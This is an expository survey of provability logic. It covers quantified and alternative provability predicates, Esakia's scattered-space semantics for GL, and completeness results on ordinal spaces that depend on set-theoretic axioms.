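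*Infinitary provability logic* (Mojtahedi, Pakhomov and Soldà, 2026) allows countably infinite conjunctions and replaces PA with theories based on a weak set theory. Löb's theorem still holds, and Solovay's construction still works under restrictive conditions. Segerberg's theorem guarantees that GL's axioms prove every formula valid on its frames, but it is unknown whether the natural infinitary axioms do the same. As a result, the exact logic is also unknown, except that it lies between two proof systems.

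### Vardanyan's theorem

Solovay's theorem does not extend to formulas with quantifiers. Suppose the modal language also has predicate symbols and quantifiers over numbers, and a realization replaces the predicate symbols with arithmetical formulas. PA proves every realization of □∀xA(x) → ∀x□A(x). The converse is false when A(x) is realized as "x does not code a proof of ⊥", because PA proves this for each number but does not prove the general statement, which is the consistency of PA.

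In 1986, Valery Vardanyan proved that no axiom system captures the quantified modal formulas whose realizations are all provable in PA, because a machine can list the theorems of any axiom system but cannot list these formulas. Their set is Π⁰₂-complete, so deciding membership in it is as hard as answering any question of the form "for every x, is there a y such that…?" with a mechanically checkable condition. The set's definition already has this form, since it requires that for every realization there is a proof in PA. No logically simpler definition of the set therefore exists. For formulas without quantifiers, Solovay's theorem replaces the same definition with a finite search through trees.

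Visser and Maartje de Jonge showed in 2006 that the set remains Π⁰₂-complete for a wide range of arithmetical theories. Vladimir Shavrukov showed in 1997 that the set of valid formulas is also undecidable if we quantify over sentences instead of numbers.

### Other provability predicates

Two predicates can be true of exactly the theorems of PA and still obey different logics. Here ▲A means that A is provable in Rosser's sense, that is, A has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬A. Whenever PA refutes A, as it does when A is 0 = 1, it also proves ¬▲A, by checking that none of the finitely many codes smaller than the refutation's is a proof of A. So PA proves ▲A → A whenever it proves or refutes A, whereas by Löb's theorem it proves □A → A only when it proves A.

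Even with Rosser's predicate, PA does not prove reflection for every sentence. Let R be a sentence such that PA ⊢ R ↔ ¬▲R. Then ▲R → R is equivalent to ▲R → ¬▲R, which is equivalent to ¬▲R and so to R. PA does not prove R, by the same argument that shows it does not prove Gödel's sentence. That argument uses only the first derivability condition, so no predicate that satisfies this condition lets a consistent PA prove reflection for all sentences. The same limit applies to any agent that adopts such a predicate.

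PA proves ¬▲⊥, so ▲ must violate the second or the third derivability condition. Either can fail because Rosser's predicate depends on which proof comes first:

- *Second condition.* Suppose that ▲(A → B) and ▲A both hold. Joining the two proofs gives a longer proof of B, and a proof of ¬B might have a smaller code. This never happens if PA is consistent, but PA cannot rule it out.
- *Third condition.* If ▲A holds, a finite calculation confirms it, so PA has a proof of ▲A. But ▲▲A also requires that no proof of ¬▲A comes earlier.

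The properties of a Rosser provability predicate depend on how one orders the proofs. Toshiyasu Arai showed in 1990 that some Rosser predicates satisfy the second derivability condition and others the third. Taishi Kurahashi later constructed a Rosser predicate whose provability logic is exactly K with the axiom ¬□⊥.

Solomon Feferman's predicate fails only the third condition. It counts A as provable if, for some n, the first n axioms of PA are consistent and imply A. PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, so the first condition holds. The second holds because two such proofs together need only the longer of the two consistent lists. PA trivially proves the consistency statement built from this predicate, so the third condition must fail. A finite calculation can confirm that a proof exists, but not that a list of axioms is consistent.

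Even predicates that satisfy all three conditions can differ. Rohit Parikh's version of provability adds a rule for inferring A from □A. Because PA is sound, the rule yields no new theorems, and the logic of the new predicate is again GL. But PA cannot prove that the two predicates are equivalent. If PA proved □⊥, Parikh's rule would give ⊥, so an equivalence would let PA prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which it does not. A modal logic can express the difference only if it has a separate box for each predicate. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) credits Shavrukov with the joint logic of ordinary and Feferman provability, and Per Lindström with that of ordinary and Parikh provability.

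## Topological semantics: Esakia's theorem on scattered spaces

Modal formulas can describe sets of points as well as sentences. If each variable stands for a subset of some set X, then "and" becomes intersection, "or" becomes union and "not" becomes complement. The diamond becomes an operation that takes one subset of X to another. In a relational model, it takes a set of worlds to the set of worlds from which at least one member is accessible. In the 1970s, Harold Simmons and Leo Esakia independently found that an older operation from topology, which takes a set to its set of limit points, also obeys the laws of GL if the space is what topologists call scattered.

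### Neighbourhoods, limit points and scattered spaces

A topological space is a set of points together with a choice of which subsets count as open. The empty set and the whole space must be open, and so must any union of open sets and the intersection of any two. On the real line with its usual topology, a set is open if it contains a small interval around each of its points.

- A *neighbourhood* of x is an open set that contains x. One can picture it as everything within some tolerance of x. Removing x leaves a *punctured neighbourhood*.
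- A *limit point* of a set A is a point x such that every neighbourhood of x contains a member of A other than x. Members of A crowd in on x, however small the tolerance. For example, 0 is a limit point of {1, 1/2, 1/3, …}, although it does not belong to that set.
- An *isolated point* of A is a member of A with a neighbourhood that contains no other member of A. It has some clear room around it.
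- The *derived set* d(A) is the set of all limit points of A.
- A space is *scattered* if every non-empty subset has an isolated point. No part of it consists entirely of points that crowd in on one another.

*Topological Approach to Provability Logic* (Dryaeva 2021), a step-by-step English account of Esakia's Russian paper, illustrates these terms with the set A that contains 0 and all real numbers from 1 to 5. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 contains no other member of A, so 0 is isolated in A. Every interval around 3 contains other members of A, so 3 is a limit point. Here d(A) consists of the numbers from 1 to 5. In general, each member of A is either isolated in A or a limit point of A, so the isolated points are the members of A outside d(A), written A ∖ d(A).

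The real line is not scattered, because it has no isolated point. Its subspace {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …} is scattered, because any non-empty subset either contains some 1/n, which is isolated, or is {0}, whose only point is isolated.

Neighbourhoods need not come from distances. Dryaeva also describes a space of four points w, x, y and z, whose non-empty open sets are {w}, {w, x}, {w, x, y} and the whole space. It is scattered because in any non-empty subset, the point that comes first in the order w, x, y, z is isolated. If the non-empty open sets are instead {w}, {x, y, z} and the whole space, the space is not scattered, because every neighbourhood of x, y or z contains all three, so {x, y, z} has no isolated point.

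### Derived set or closure

In Esakia's semantics, ◇A is true at x if x is a limit point of the set where A is true. Since □A is equivalent to ¬◇¬A, it is true at x if A is true throughout some punctured neighbourhood of x, meaning a neighbourhood with x removed. If x is an isolated point, one of its punctured neighbourhoods is empty, so □A is true at x for every A, as at a world with no successors. □⊥ is true only at isolated points. A formula is valid on a space if it is true at every point under every assignment of subsets to its variables.

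J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski had suggested both this reading and a second one in 1944, according to *Common Knowledge Always, Forever* (2026). In the second reading, ◇A is the closure of A, which is A together with its limit points. □A is then true at x if A is true throughout some neighbourhood of x, including at x itself.

| | ◇ as closure | ◇ as derived set |
|---|---|---|
| □A is true at x if A is true | on a whole neighbourhood of x | on a neighbourhood of x, except perhaps at x |
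| Non-empty spaces that validate □p → p | all | none |
| Logic of all spaces | S4 | wK4 |
| Non-empty spaces that validate Löb's axiom | none | the scattered ones |

Under the derived-set reading, □p → p fails at any point x if p is false at x and true everywhere else. Under the closure reading, □⊥ is false everywhere, so □⊥ → ⊥ is true everywhere, and so is □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom therefore fails at every point. The closure reading suits logics with the reflection principle, such as S4. *Dynamic Cantor Derivative Logic* (2021) lists S4 as the logic of the real line, and Takapui (2024), in *General topological semantics for provability logics*, gives McKinsey and Tarski's general version, which covers every metric space without isolated points.

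The logic wK4 adds to K the axiom (A ∧ □A) → □□A, a weak form of axiom 4. If A and □A are true at x, then A is true throughout some open neighbourhood U of x. Since U is also a neighbourhood of each of its other points, □A is true at those points, and so □□A is true at x. The assumption that A is true at x is needed. In a space with two points, x and y, whose only open sets are the empty set and the whole space, if p is true only at y, then □p is true at x but false at y, so □□p is false at x. Axiom 4 is valid exactly on the spaces in which every derived set contains its own limit points. These include the real line and every scattered space.

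### Which spaces validate Löb's axiom

A space validates Löb's axiom exactly when it is scattered. For the proof, it is convenient to write the axiom with diamonds, as ◇p → ◇(p ∧ ¬◇p). If A is the set where p is true, this means that d(A) is contained in d(A ∖ d(A)). The opposite inclusion holds in every space, since a smaller set has no additional limit points. So a space validates Löb's axiom exactly when every subset A satisfies

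d(A) = d(A ∖ d(A)).

In other words, every limit point of A is a limit point of the isolated points of A.

*Scattered spaces satisfy the identity.* Let x be a limit point of A, and let U be any neighbourhood of x. Then U ∩ A is not empty, so it has an isolated point y. Some neighbourhood V of y contains no other point of U ∩ A. Then U ∩ V is a neighbourhood of y that contains no other point of A, so y is isolated in A. Since x is a limit point of A, y is not x. So every neighbourhood of x contains an isolated point of A other than x, as the identity requires.

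*Spaces that satisfy the identity are scattered.* Let A be any non-empty subset. If d(A) is empty, every member of A is an isolated point of A. If d(A) is non-empty, then by the identity d(A ∖ d(A)) is also non-empty. The empty set has no limit points, so A ∖ d(A) has a member, which is an isolated point of A.

A countermodel makes the second direction more concrete. If a space is not scattered, it has a non-empty subset S without isolated points. Let p be false on S and true everywhere else. Every punctured neighbourhood of a point in S contains another point of S, so □p is false throughout S. Hence □p → p is true everywhere, and Löb's axiom fails at every point of S. The set S has the same role as the infinite chain in the proof for frames.

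In *Topological Aspects of Suitable Theories* (1975), Simmons treated the sentences of a theory as if they were sets and ◇A as if it were the derived set of A. Simmons stressed that the resulting structures are "definitely not genuine topological spaces". A theory is "scattered" in this sense if, whenever A is consistent with it, so is A ∧ ¬◇A. Simmons showed that a theory is scattered exactly when it satisfies Löb's theorem. The sentence □⊥ takes the place of the set of isolated points. The theory fails to prove its own consistency exactly when this "set" is not empty, and it proves its own inconsistency exactly when every "point" is isolated.

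The paper appeared before Solovay's theorem and, according to Beklemishev and Gabelaia, was largely ignored. Esakia, who knew Solovay's work, presented the result for genuine spaces at a conference in Moscow in 1978 and published it in 1981.

### The real line and the space ω+1

Löb's axiom fails on the real line. Suppose p is false at every number. Every punctured neighbourhood contains numbers, so □p is false everywhere. Then □p → p is true everywhere, and the axiom fails at every point.

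The space ω+1 consists of the natural numbers and a point ω after all of them. Each number is isolated, and the neighbourhoods of ω are the sets that contain ω and all but finitely many numbers. The space is homeomorphic to {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …}, with 0 corresponding to ω. It is scattered, so it validates all of GL. In the table, p is true at the even numbers and false elsewhere.

| Formula | At each natural number | At ω |
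|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true |
| □p | true | false |
| □¬p | true | false |

The formula □□⊥ is true at ω because □⊥ is true at every natural number. It is therefore valid on ω+1, although GL does not prove it, so the logic of this one scattered space is stronger than GL.

This logic is exactly GL with the added axiom □□⊥. Any formula it does not prove is false somewhere on a tree of height at most 1, where a root sees k other worlds. If the formula fails at the root and k is not 0, number the other worlds from 0 to k − 1. Then give each natural number n the truth values of world n mod k, and give ω those of the root. Every neighbourhood of ω contains copies of all k worlds, so the formula is false at ω. If the formula instead fails at a world that sees nothing, it is enough to copy that world's truth values to the number 0. Beklemishev and Gabelaia use the same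 map from ω+1 to these trees. The last two rows of the table copy the earlier countermodel to □p ∨ □¬p, with the even numbers replacing one world and the odd numbers the other.

This logic is also the provability logic of PA + □□⊥, by Visser's result about theories that prove some □ⁿ⊥.

### Why the operation determines the topology

Suppose δ is an operation on the subsets of a set X that satisfies the identities of a Magari algebra: δ(∅) = ∅, δ(A ∪ B) = δ(A) ∪ δ(B), and δ(A) = δ(A ∖ δ(A)). Esakia proved that X has exactly one topology in which δ(A) is the derived set of A for every A ⊆ X, and that this topology is scattered.

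1. Call a set C closed if it contains δ(C), and call its complement open. By the second identity, enlarging a set never removes anything from its image under δ. It follows that the union of two closed sets is closed, and so is any intersection of closed sets. The empty set and X are closed as well, so the open sets form a topology.
2. The smallest closed set that contains A is A ∪ δ(A). It is closed because δ(δ(A)) is contained in δ(A), which is axiom 4 and follows from the three identities. Every closed set that contains A must also contain δ(A).
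3. No point x belongs to δ({x}). If x did, then {x} ∖ δ({x}) would be empty. By the third identity, δ({x}) would equal δ(∅), which is empty, so x would not belong to it after all.
4. So x belongs to δ(A) exactly when it belongs to δ(A ∖ {x}), because the second identity splits δ(A) into δ(A ∖ {x}) and, if x is in A, δ({x}).
5. Since x is not in A ∖ {x}, step 2 shows that x belongs to δ(A ∖ {x}) exactly when it lies in the closure of A ∖ {x}. This means that every neighbourhood of x contains a member of A other than x, so x is a limit point of A.

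No other topology has the same derived sets. A set is closed exactly when it contains all its limit points, so the derived-set operation determines which sets are closed. By the Simmons–Esakia correspondence, the third identity makes the space scattered.

Scattered spaces are therefore the only way to interpret GL using all subsets of a set. *Periodic frames* (2024) cites this result to justify treating every neighbourhood frame for GL, a power set with an operation that obeys GL's laws, as a topological space. The theorem does not turn PA's own algebra of sentences into a space of points, so Simmons was right to speak only of an analogy. That algebra is not a power set, because every sentence consistent with PA follows from a strictly stronger consistent sentence, while a set with one member has no smaller non-empty subset.

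### Frames as spaces, and Esakia's completeness theorem

The frames of GL are a special case of scattered spaces. Given a transitive and irreflexive relation, a set of worlds is open in the *upset topology* if it contains every world that any of its members sees. The smallest neighbourhood of x consists of x and the worlds that x sees. So x is a limit point of A exactly when x sees a member of A, and every formula has the same truth value at x in the relational and topological semantics.

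In the upset topology, a member of a set A of worlds is isolated in A exactly when it sees no member of A. If a non-empty set has no isolated point, each member sees a member, so the set contains an infinite ascending chain. Conversely, the worlds on any such chain form a set without isolated points. So the upset topology is scattered exactly when the relation is conversely well-founded. Dryaeva's scattered space of four points comes from the chain in which z sees y, x and w, y sees x and w, and x sees w. The space ω+1 does not come from any relation, because ω has no smallest neighbourhood: removing a natural number from any neighbourhood of ω leaves a smaller one.

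By Esakia's completeness theorem (1981), GL proves a formula exactly when it is valid on every scattered space. Soundness follows from the correspondence because scattered spaces validate Löb's axiom, every space validates the other axioms, and the rules preserve validity. For the other direction, suppose GL does not prove A. By Segerberg's theorem, A is false somewhere on a finite transitive irreflexive tree. This tree with its upset topology is a scattered space on which A is false.

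The correspondence identifies the spaces on which Löb's axiom is valid, and the completeness theorem adds that every formula valid on all those spaces is a theorem of GL. Summaries often merge the two results, as Takapui does in crediting Esakia and Simmons with completeness. Simmons's paper, however, ends by asking which modal system corresponds to Peano arithmetic. *(Non-)well-founded derivations in the provability logic GLP* (2025) credits Simmons and Esakia with showing that scattered spaces satisfy the identities, and Esakia alone with the uniqueness of the topology.

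A single countable space is also enough. There are only countably many finite trees, up to a renaming of worlds. Taking one copy of each, with no world in one tree seeing a world in another, gives a scattered space on which every formula that GL does not prove fails somewhere. The next section discusses the ordinals, which are less artificial examples.

Under the closure reading, the logic of all scattered spaces is Grz. This follows from completeness together with Goldblatt and Boolos's result, because the closure reading interprets the box of A as A ∧ □A, where □ is the derived-set box. In arithmetic, A ∧ □A means "A is provable and true".

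### Rank and height

Removing all isolated points from a scattered space X leaves the set d(X). Some of its points may be isolated in d(X), and removing those leaves d(d(X)). The *rank* of a point is the stage at which it is removed, counting from 0. In ω+1, every natural number has rank 0 and ω has rank 1. If some points remain after every finite stage, the process continues with the infinite stages ω, ω+1 and so on. Georg Cantor showed that a space is scattered exactly when this process eventually removes every point. On the real line, it removes nothing. Cantor had studied such sets in his work on trigonometric series, where he proved that if a series converges to zero everywhere except perhaps on a set that finitely many stages exhaust, all its coefficients are zero.

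On a finite tree with the upset topology, a world's rank equals its height. Repeatedly removing the isolated points eliminates the worlds that see nothing first, then the worlds that see only those, and so on. In any scattered space, □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the points of rank less than n, just as in a finite tree it is true at exactly the worlds of height less than n.

Rank is also defined for some worlds that have no height. In the earlier model with separate chains of every finite length, the root has no height because there is no longest chain above it. But it has rank ω, because it remains after every finite stage and is the only world left at stage ω.

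On scattered spaces, induction on rank replaces induction on height. Razumnyi and Shamkanov (2026), in *Topological Completeness of the Predicate Modal Calculus QGL with Non-Well-Founded Derivations*, show that the points of lower rank than x form a punctured neighbourhood of x. To prove that □A and □B agree at x, it is therefore enough that A and B agree at all points of lower rank. This is why the earlier proof that fixed points are unique works on every scattered space.

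Beklemishev and Gabelaia prove that every neighbourhood of x also contains points of each rank below x's. So if B is a letterless formula, □B is true at x exactly when B is true at all lower ranks. The truth value of a letterless formula at a point therefore depends only on the point's rank.

### What limit points add to relations

The formulas in the earlier set Σ, namely ◇p₀ and every □(pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁), can all be true together at a point of a scattered space, but not at any world of a frame for GL.

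For each n, take a chain of worlds wₙ,₀, …, wₙ,ₙ in which later worlds are accessible from earlier ones, and let pᵢ be true at the worlds wₙ,ᵢ. Give the chains the upset topology. Add a point r whose open neighbourhoods consist of r, all but finitely many whole chains, and possibly open subsets of the remaining chains. This space is scattered because every non-empty subset either is {r} or contains a point on some chain, and the subset's last point on that chain is isolated in the subset.

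- ◇p₀ is true at r, because every neighbourhood of r contains some world wₙ,₀.
- □(pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁) is true at r, because pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁ fails only at the end of chain i, and a neighbourhood of r can leave out that chain.

If r were instead a root that sees every chain, each of these boxed formulas would be false at r, because it would fail at the end of one chain. In the topological model, each formula can use a different neighbourhood of r.

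GL with countably many variables is strongly complete for the class of all scattered spaces. Golshani and colleagues credit this result to Esakia, but *Topological semantics of conservativity and interpretability logics* (2021) credits it to Valentin Shehtman.

The same freedom matters for formulas with quantifiers. The Barcan formula ∀y□P(y) → □∀yP(y) is valid in relational models where every world has the same objects, but it is false under some arithmetical realizations, as the earlier example about proofs of ⊥ showed. Razumnyi and Shamkanov refute it on a space with the topology of ω+1. Let the objects be a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and let P(aₖ) be true at the number n exactly when k < n. Each P(aₖ) is then true at all numbers greater than k, so ∀y□P(y) is true at ω. But P(aₙ) is false at every number n, so □∀yP(y) is false at ω.

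Franco Montagna showed that QGL, which adds the usual quantifier axioms and rules to GL, is incomplete both for relational models and for arithmetic. Razumnyi and Shamkanov extend QGL with infinite proofs, in which every infinite branch must use necessitation infinitely often, and prove the extended system complete for scattered spaces with a fixed set of objects. These proofs are sound because ranks cannot decrease forever. If the conclusion were false at some point, one could follow false formulas up an infinite branch of the proof, and each use of necessitation would lead from a false □A to a point of lower rank where A is false.

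## GL on the ordinals: one space that suffices, and where set theory enters

Esakia's completeness theorem uses the class of all scattered spaces, and the single countable space mentioned after it is assembled from trees. The ordinals give a much more natural space whose logic is exactly GL. They also satisfy infinite sets of formulas that no frame for GL can satisfy. But with uncountably many variables or finer topologies, some results depend on axioms beyond the standard ones of set theory.

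### Ordinals and the interval topology

The ordinals continue the natural numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, … come ω, ω+1, ω+2, …, then ω·2. Later come ω·3, ω·4, …, then ω², ω³, …, and the first ordinal after all these powers is ω^ω. A successor ordinal, such as ω+1, comes immediately after another ordinal. A limit ordinal, such as ω·2 or ω², is neither 0 nor a successor. Every non-empty set of ordinals has a least member, so no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. Set theorists identify each ordinal with the set of smaller ones, so ωⁿ+1 is the space of all ordinals up to and including ωⁿ.

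In the interval topology, 0 and the successors are isolated. Every neighbourhood of a limit ordinal α contains all the ordinals between some β < α and α. At a limit ordinal α, therefore:

- ◇A is true if, for every β < α, A is true somewhere between β and α;
- □A is true if, for some β < α, A is true everywhere between β and α.

Ordinals above α make no difference. The space is scattered because the least member of any non-empty subset is isolated in that subset.

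Every nonzero ordinal below ω^ω can be written as a sum of powers of ω with the largest powers first, and its rank is the last exponent. For example, ω²·3 has rank 2, ω²·3 + ω·5 has rank 1, and ω²·3 + 7 has rank 0. The highest rank in ωⁿ+1 is n, and only the point ωⁿ has it. Since □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true at all points of rank at most n, it is valid on ωⁿ+1, although GL does not prove it. Every ordinal below ω^ω is smaller than some ωⁿ, so its logic also contains one of these formulas and is stronger than GL.

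### The Abashidze–Blass theorem

Merab Abashidze (1985) and Andreas Blass (1990) independently proved that GL is exactly the logic of each ordinal from ω^ω up with the interval topology.

The proof copies finite trees onto ordinals. A function f from an ordinal onto the worlds of a finite tree is a *d-map* if every α in its domain meets two conditions:

- some punctured neighbourhood of α contains only ordinals that f sends to worlds accessible from f(α);
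- every punctured neighbourhood of α contains, for each world accessible from f(α), an ordinal that f sends to it.

If each variable has the same truth value at every ordinal α as at the world f(α), then by induction so does every formula. The earlier map from ω+1 onto a root with k successors was a d-map.

For a slightly larger case, let a root r see a, b and c, let a see b, and let there be no other links. This function from ω²+1 is a d-map onto the tree:

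| Ordinals | World |
|---|---|
| 0, ω+1, ω·2+1, ω·3+1, … | c |
| all other successors | b |
| ω, ω·2, ω·3, … | a |
| ω² | r |

Just below each ω·k, every ordinal goes to b, the only world that a sees. Every neighbourhood of ω² contains ordinals that go to a, b and c. Now let p be true only at c. The formula

◇(p ∧ □⊥) → □(◇⊤ → ◇p)

is false at r, because r sees c but a does not. It is therefore false at ω² when p is true at 0, ω+1, ω·2+1 and so on. These isolated points accumulate at ω² but not at any ω·k.

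Larger trees work the same way. Suppose we have a d-map from an ordinal interval onto the subtree rooted at each immediate successor of the root. We place copies of these intervals one after another, repeating each infinitely often, and send the first ordinal after all of them to the root. By induction, every tree of height n is the image of ωⁿ+1 under a d-map. If GL does not prove a formula, Segerberg's theorem gives a finite tree that refutes it, and we can pull the countermodel back along the d-map to some ωⁿ+1. Since ωⁿ+1 is an open subset of every ordinal from ω^ω up, the formula fails on those ordinals too.

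The interval topology is essential. If the ordinals are instead treated as a frame in which each ordinal sees all smaller ones, only 0 sees nothing, so the formula ◇(p ∧ □⊥) ∧ ◇(¬p ∧ □⊥) is never true, although it is consistent with GL. The topology of this frame, which Beklemishev and Gabelaia call the left topology, validates the axioms of GL.3, the logic of finite chains.

### Strong completeness

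Every formula that GL does not prove is false at some point of the space ω^ω, under some valuation. But some infinite sets of formulas are consistent with GL and still cannot be satisfied at any point of this space. For example, ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥, … are never all true at one point, because every point has finite rank. Adding the point ω^ω, which has rank ω, removes this limitation. Aguilera and Fernández-Duque (2015), in *Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Ordinal Spaces*, proved that GL with countably many variables is strongly complete for every ordinal greater than ω^ω.

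To see why, let Γ be a maximal consistent set. If Γ contains □⊥, we can make it true at an isolated point. Otherwise, we list the formulas ψ for which ◇ψ is in Γ as ψ₀, ψ₁, …, repeating each infinitely often. We also list the formulas φ for which □φ is in Γ as φ₀, φ₁, … and then proceed as follows:

1. For each i, take the finite set that contains ψᵢ and every φⱼ ∧ □φⱼ with j < i. It is consistent, because Γ implies that its conjunction is possible.
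2. By Segerberg's theorem, this set is true at the root of some finite tree. A d-map turns the tree into an ordinal interval whose last point makes the set true.
3. Place these intervals one after another, and let α be the first ordinal after all of them. Each interval is shorter than ω^ω, so α is at most ω^ω.
4. Make a variable true at α exactly when it is in Γ.

Each φⱼ is true throughout every interval after the j-th, so □φⱼ is true at α. Each ψ is true at the ends of infinitely many intervals, so ◇ψ is true at α. By induction, the formulas true at α are exactly those in Γ.

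One example is the earlier set Σ, which no frame for GL can satisfy. It contains ◇p₀ and □(pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁) for every i. Let pᵢ be true at exactly those points that, for some n ≥ i, lie strictly between ωⁿ and ωⁿ⁺¹ and have rank n − i.

| Strictly between | p₀ true at rank | p₁ true at rank | p₂ true at rank | p₃ true at rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and ω | 0 | – | – | – |
| ω and ω² | 1 | 0 | – | – |
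| ω² and ω³ | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| ω³ and ω⁴ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At the point ω^ω, ◇p₀ is true because p₀ is true somewhere in every row. If pᵢ is true at a point x between ωⁿ and ωⁿ⁺¹, and n > i, then x has rank at least 1, so points whose rank is one lower accumulate at x. Since pᵢ₊₁ is true at those points, ◇pᵢ₊₁ is true at x. So pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁ is true at every ordinal from ωⁱ⁺¹ up to ω^ω, and □(pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁) is true at ω^ω.

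The implication fails in the row n = i, where pᵢ is true at isolated points. So each formula in Σ holds from some stage on, but there is no stage from which they all hold. From a point where p₀ is true, we can step down to a point where p₁ is true, then to one where p₂ is true, and so on, but only n times if we start between ωⁿ and ωⁿ⁺¹.

### Uncountably many variables

PA has only countably many sentences, so for uncountable sets of variables the question concerns only spaces. Let ℵ₀ be the number of natural numbers, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ the next two infinite sizes, and 2^ℵ₀ the number of sets of natural numbers. For any infinite size κ, let κ⁺ be the next larger size. ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory, proves that 2^ℵ₀ is at least ℵ₁ but does not determine its exact size.

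Countable spaces no longer suffice once there are (2^ℵ₀)⁺ variables. Aguilera and Fernández-Duque take the formulas ◇p for every variable p and □¬(p ∧ q) for every two different variables p and q. A countable space has at most 2^ℵ₀ subsets, so some two variables p and q must be true at exactly the same points. Then ◇p and □¬(p ∧ q) can't both be true at any point of the space.

This argument doesn't rule out longer ordinals, but Golshani and colleagues proved that none works. They index the variables by the ordinals below (2^ℵ₀)⁺ and take the formulas ◇p_ξ for every ξ and □(p_ξ → ◇p_η) whenever ξ < η. They then suppose that all these formulas are true at α.

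- *A countable sequence α₀ < α₁ < … converges to α.* Each implication p_ξ → ◇p_η is true everywhere between some αₙ and α. Colour the pair ξ, η with the least such n. By the Erdős–Rado theorem, if we colour the pairs from a set of size (2^ℵ₀)⁺ with countably many colours, some uncountable subset has only one colour on its pairs. Choose ξ₀ < ξ₁ < … from this subset, and let n be its colour. Between αₙ and α, each point where one of these variables is true has a smaller point where the next one is true. This gives an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.
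- *No countable sequence converges to α.* Take any ξ₀ < ξ₁ < … and the countably many implications between neighbours in this list. Each holds from some stage below α, and since no countable sequence reaches α, they all hold from a common stage. The same contradiction follows.

For smaller languages, Golshani and Zoghifard (2026) proved in *Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Languages of Size at Most Continuum* that GL is strongly complete for the space ω^ω+1 if there are fewer than 𝔭 variables. The pseudo-intersection number 𝔭 is the smallest size of a family of infinite sets of natural numbers such that any finitely many members have infinitely many numbers in common, but no infinite set has all but finitely many of its elements in every member. It lies between ℵ₁ and 2^ℵ₀. They also proved strong completeness for ω^ω+1 if there are ℵ₁ variables, even when 𝔭 is ℵ₁.

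The number 𝔭 appears because the earlier proof uses a single countable sequence of finite models. For each □φ in Γ, all but finitely many of the models must satisfy φ ∧ □φ, and for each ◇ψ in Γ, infinitely many must satisfy ψ. When Γ is uncountable, we can no longer put these conditions in a countable list and meet them one at a time, but a suitable sequence still exists if Γ has fewer than 𝔭 formulas. For ℵ₁ variables, Golshani and Zoghifard replace this step with a model-theoretic argument.

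| Number of variables | Is GL strongly complete for ω^ω+1? |
|---|---|
| ℵ₀ | yes |
| ℵ₁ | yes |
| fewer than 𝔭 | yes |
| ℵ₂ | ZFC does not decide |
| (2^ℵ₀)⁺ or more | no |

For ℵ₂ variables, the answer is yes if 𝔭 is greater than ℵ₂, which is consistent with ZFC. It is no under the continuum hypothesis (2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁), because (2^ℵ₀)⁺ is then ℵ₂. The answer can be no even when 2^ℵ₀ is greater than ℵ₂. Golshani and Zoghifard show that the set from Golshani and colleagues, restricted to κ variables, has a model on an ordinal exactly when the pairs of ordinals below κ can be coloured with countably many colours so that the consecutive pairs in every infinite increasing sequence receive infinitely many colours. According to an unpublished result of Stevo Todorčević, it is consistent that no such colouring exists for κ = ℵ₂ although 2^ℵ₀ is larger.

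Golshani and colleagues also proved that GL with any infinite number κ of variables is strongly complete for a class of tree-like spaces, the κ-bouquets. Golshani and Zoghifard list as an open question whether a single space would suffice. The disjoint union of all the required spaces always does, so the interesting question is whether a *natural* space exists, as Aguilera and Fernández-Duque originally asked.

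### The club topology

A finer topology has more open sets and so fewer limit points. The club topology on the ordinals is finer than the interval topology and involves two notions from set theory.

- An ordinal has *uncountable cofinality* if it is a limit ordinal and no countable sequence of smaller ordinals converges to it. The first is ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal.
- A *club* in such an ordinal α is a set of ordinals below α that has members arbitrarily close to α and contains all its own limit points below α. The name abbreviates "closed unbounded".

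Only ordinals of uncountable cofinality are limit points in the club topology. At such an α, □A is true if A is true throughout some club in α. ◇A is true if the set where A is true is *stationary* in α, meaning that it meets every club in α.

GL is not strongly complete for this topology, even with countably many variables. The intersection of countably many clubs in α is always a club. So if every formula in Σ were true at α, all the implications pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁ would hold on a single club, and we could again build an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

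Ordinary completeness depends on set theory. We refuted the formula ◇(p ∧ □⊥) → □(◇⊤ → ◇p) at ω² by writing down a suitable set of isolated points. To refute it in the club topology at ω₂, the first ordinal with more than ℵ₁ predecessors, we need a set P of isolated points that is stationary in ω₂. P must also fail to *reflect* at a stationary set of ordinals β < ω₂ of uncountable cofinality, meaning that for each such β, the part of P below β is not stationary in β. ZFC does not settle how often stationary sets reflect.

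Blass proved two results about this. First, GL is complete for the club topology if Ronald Jensen's square principle holds for every uncountable cardinal below ℵ_ω, the first cardinal above all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. (Set theorists write square principles with a box, but it is unrelated to the box for provability.) Square principles provide stationary sets that do not reflect. They hold in Gödel's constructible universe, so ZFC cannot refute completeness if ZFC is consistent.

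The second result concerns Mahlo cardinals, which are so large that the regular cardinals below them form a stationary set. ZFC plus "GL is incomplete for the club topology" is consistent if and only if ZFC plus "there is a Mahlo cardinal" is consistent. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal implies that ZFC is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists. Golshani and colleagues also mention the possibility that the logic of the club topology is GL.3 under the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice.

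### Derived topologies

The club topology belongs to a sequence of topologies, each derived from the one before. The *derived topology* of a space is the coarsest topology in which every original open set and every derived set d(A) is open. On the ordinals, the derived topology of the left topology is the interval topology, and the derived topology of the interval topology is the club topology. On a countable ordinal, the club topology is discrete (every point is isolated) because each limit ordinal is the only limit point of some sequence.

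The Mahlo topology comes next after the club topology. Its first limit point, if it has one, is the first doubly reflecting cardinal, a cardinal such that any two of its stationary subsets reflect at a common smaller ordinal. ZFC does not decide whether such a cardinal exists. If there is none, the Mahlo topology is discrete and validates □⊥, so its logic is much stronger than GL.

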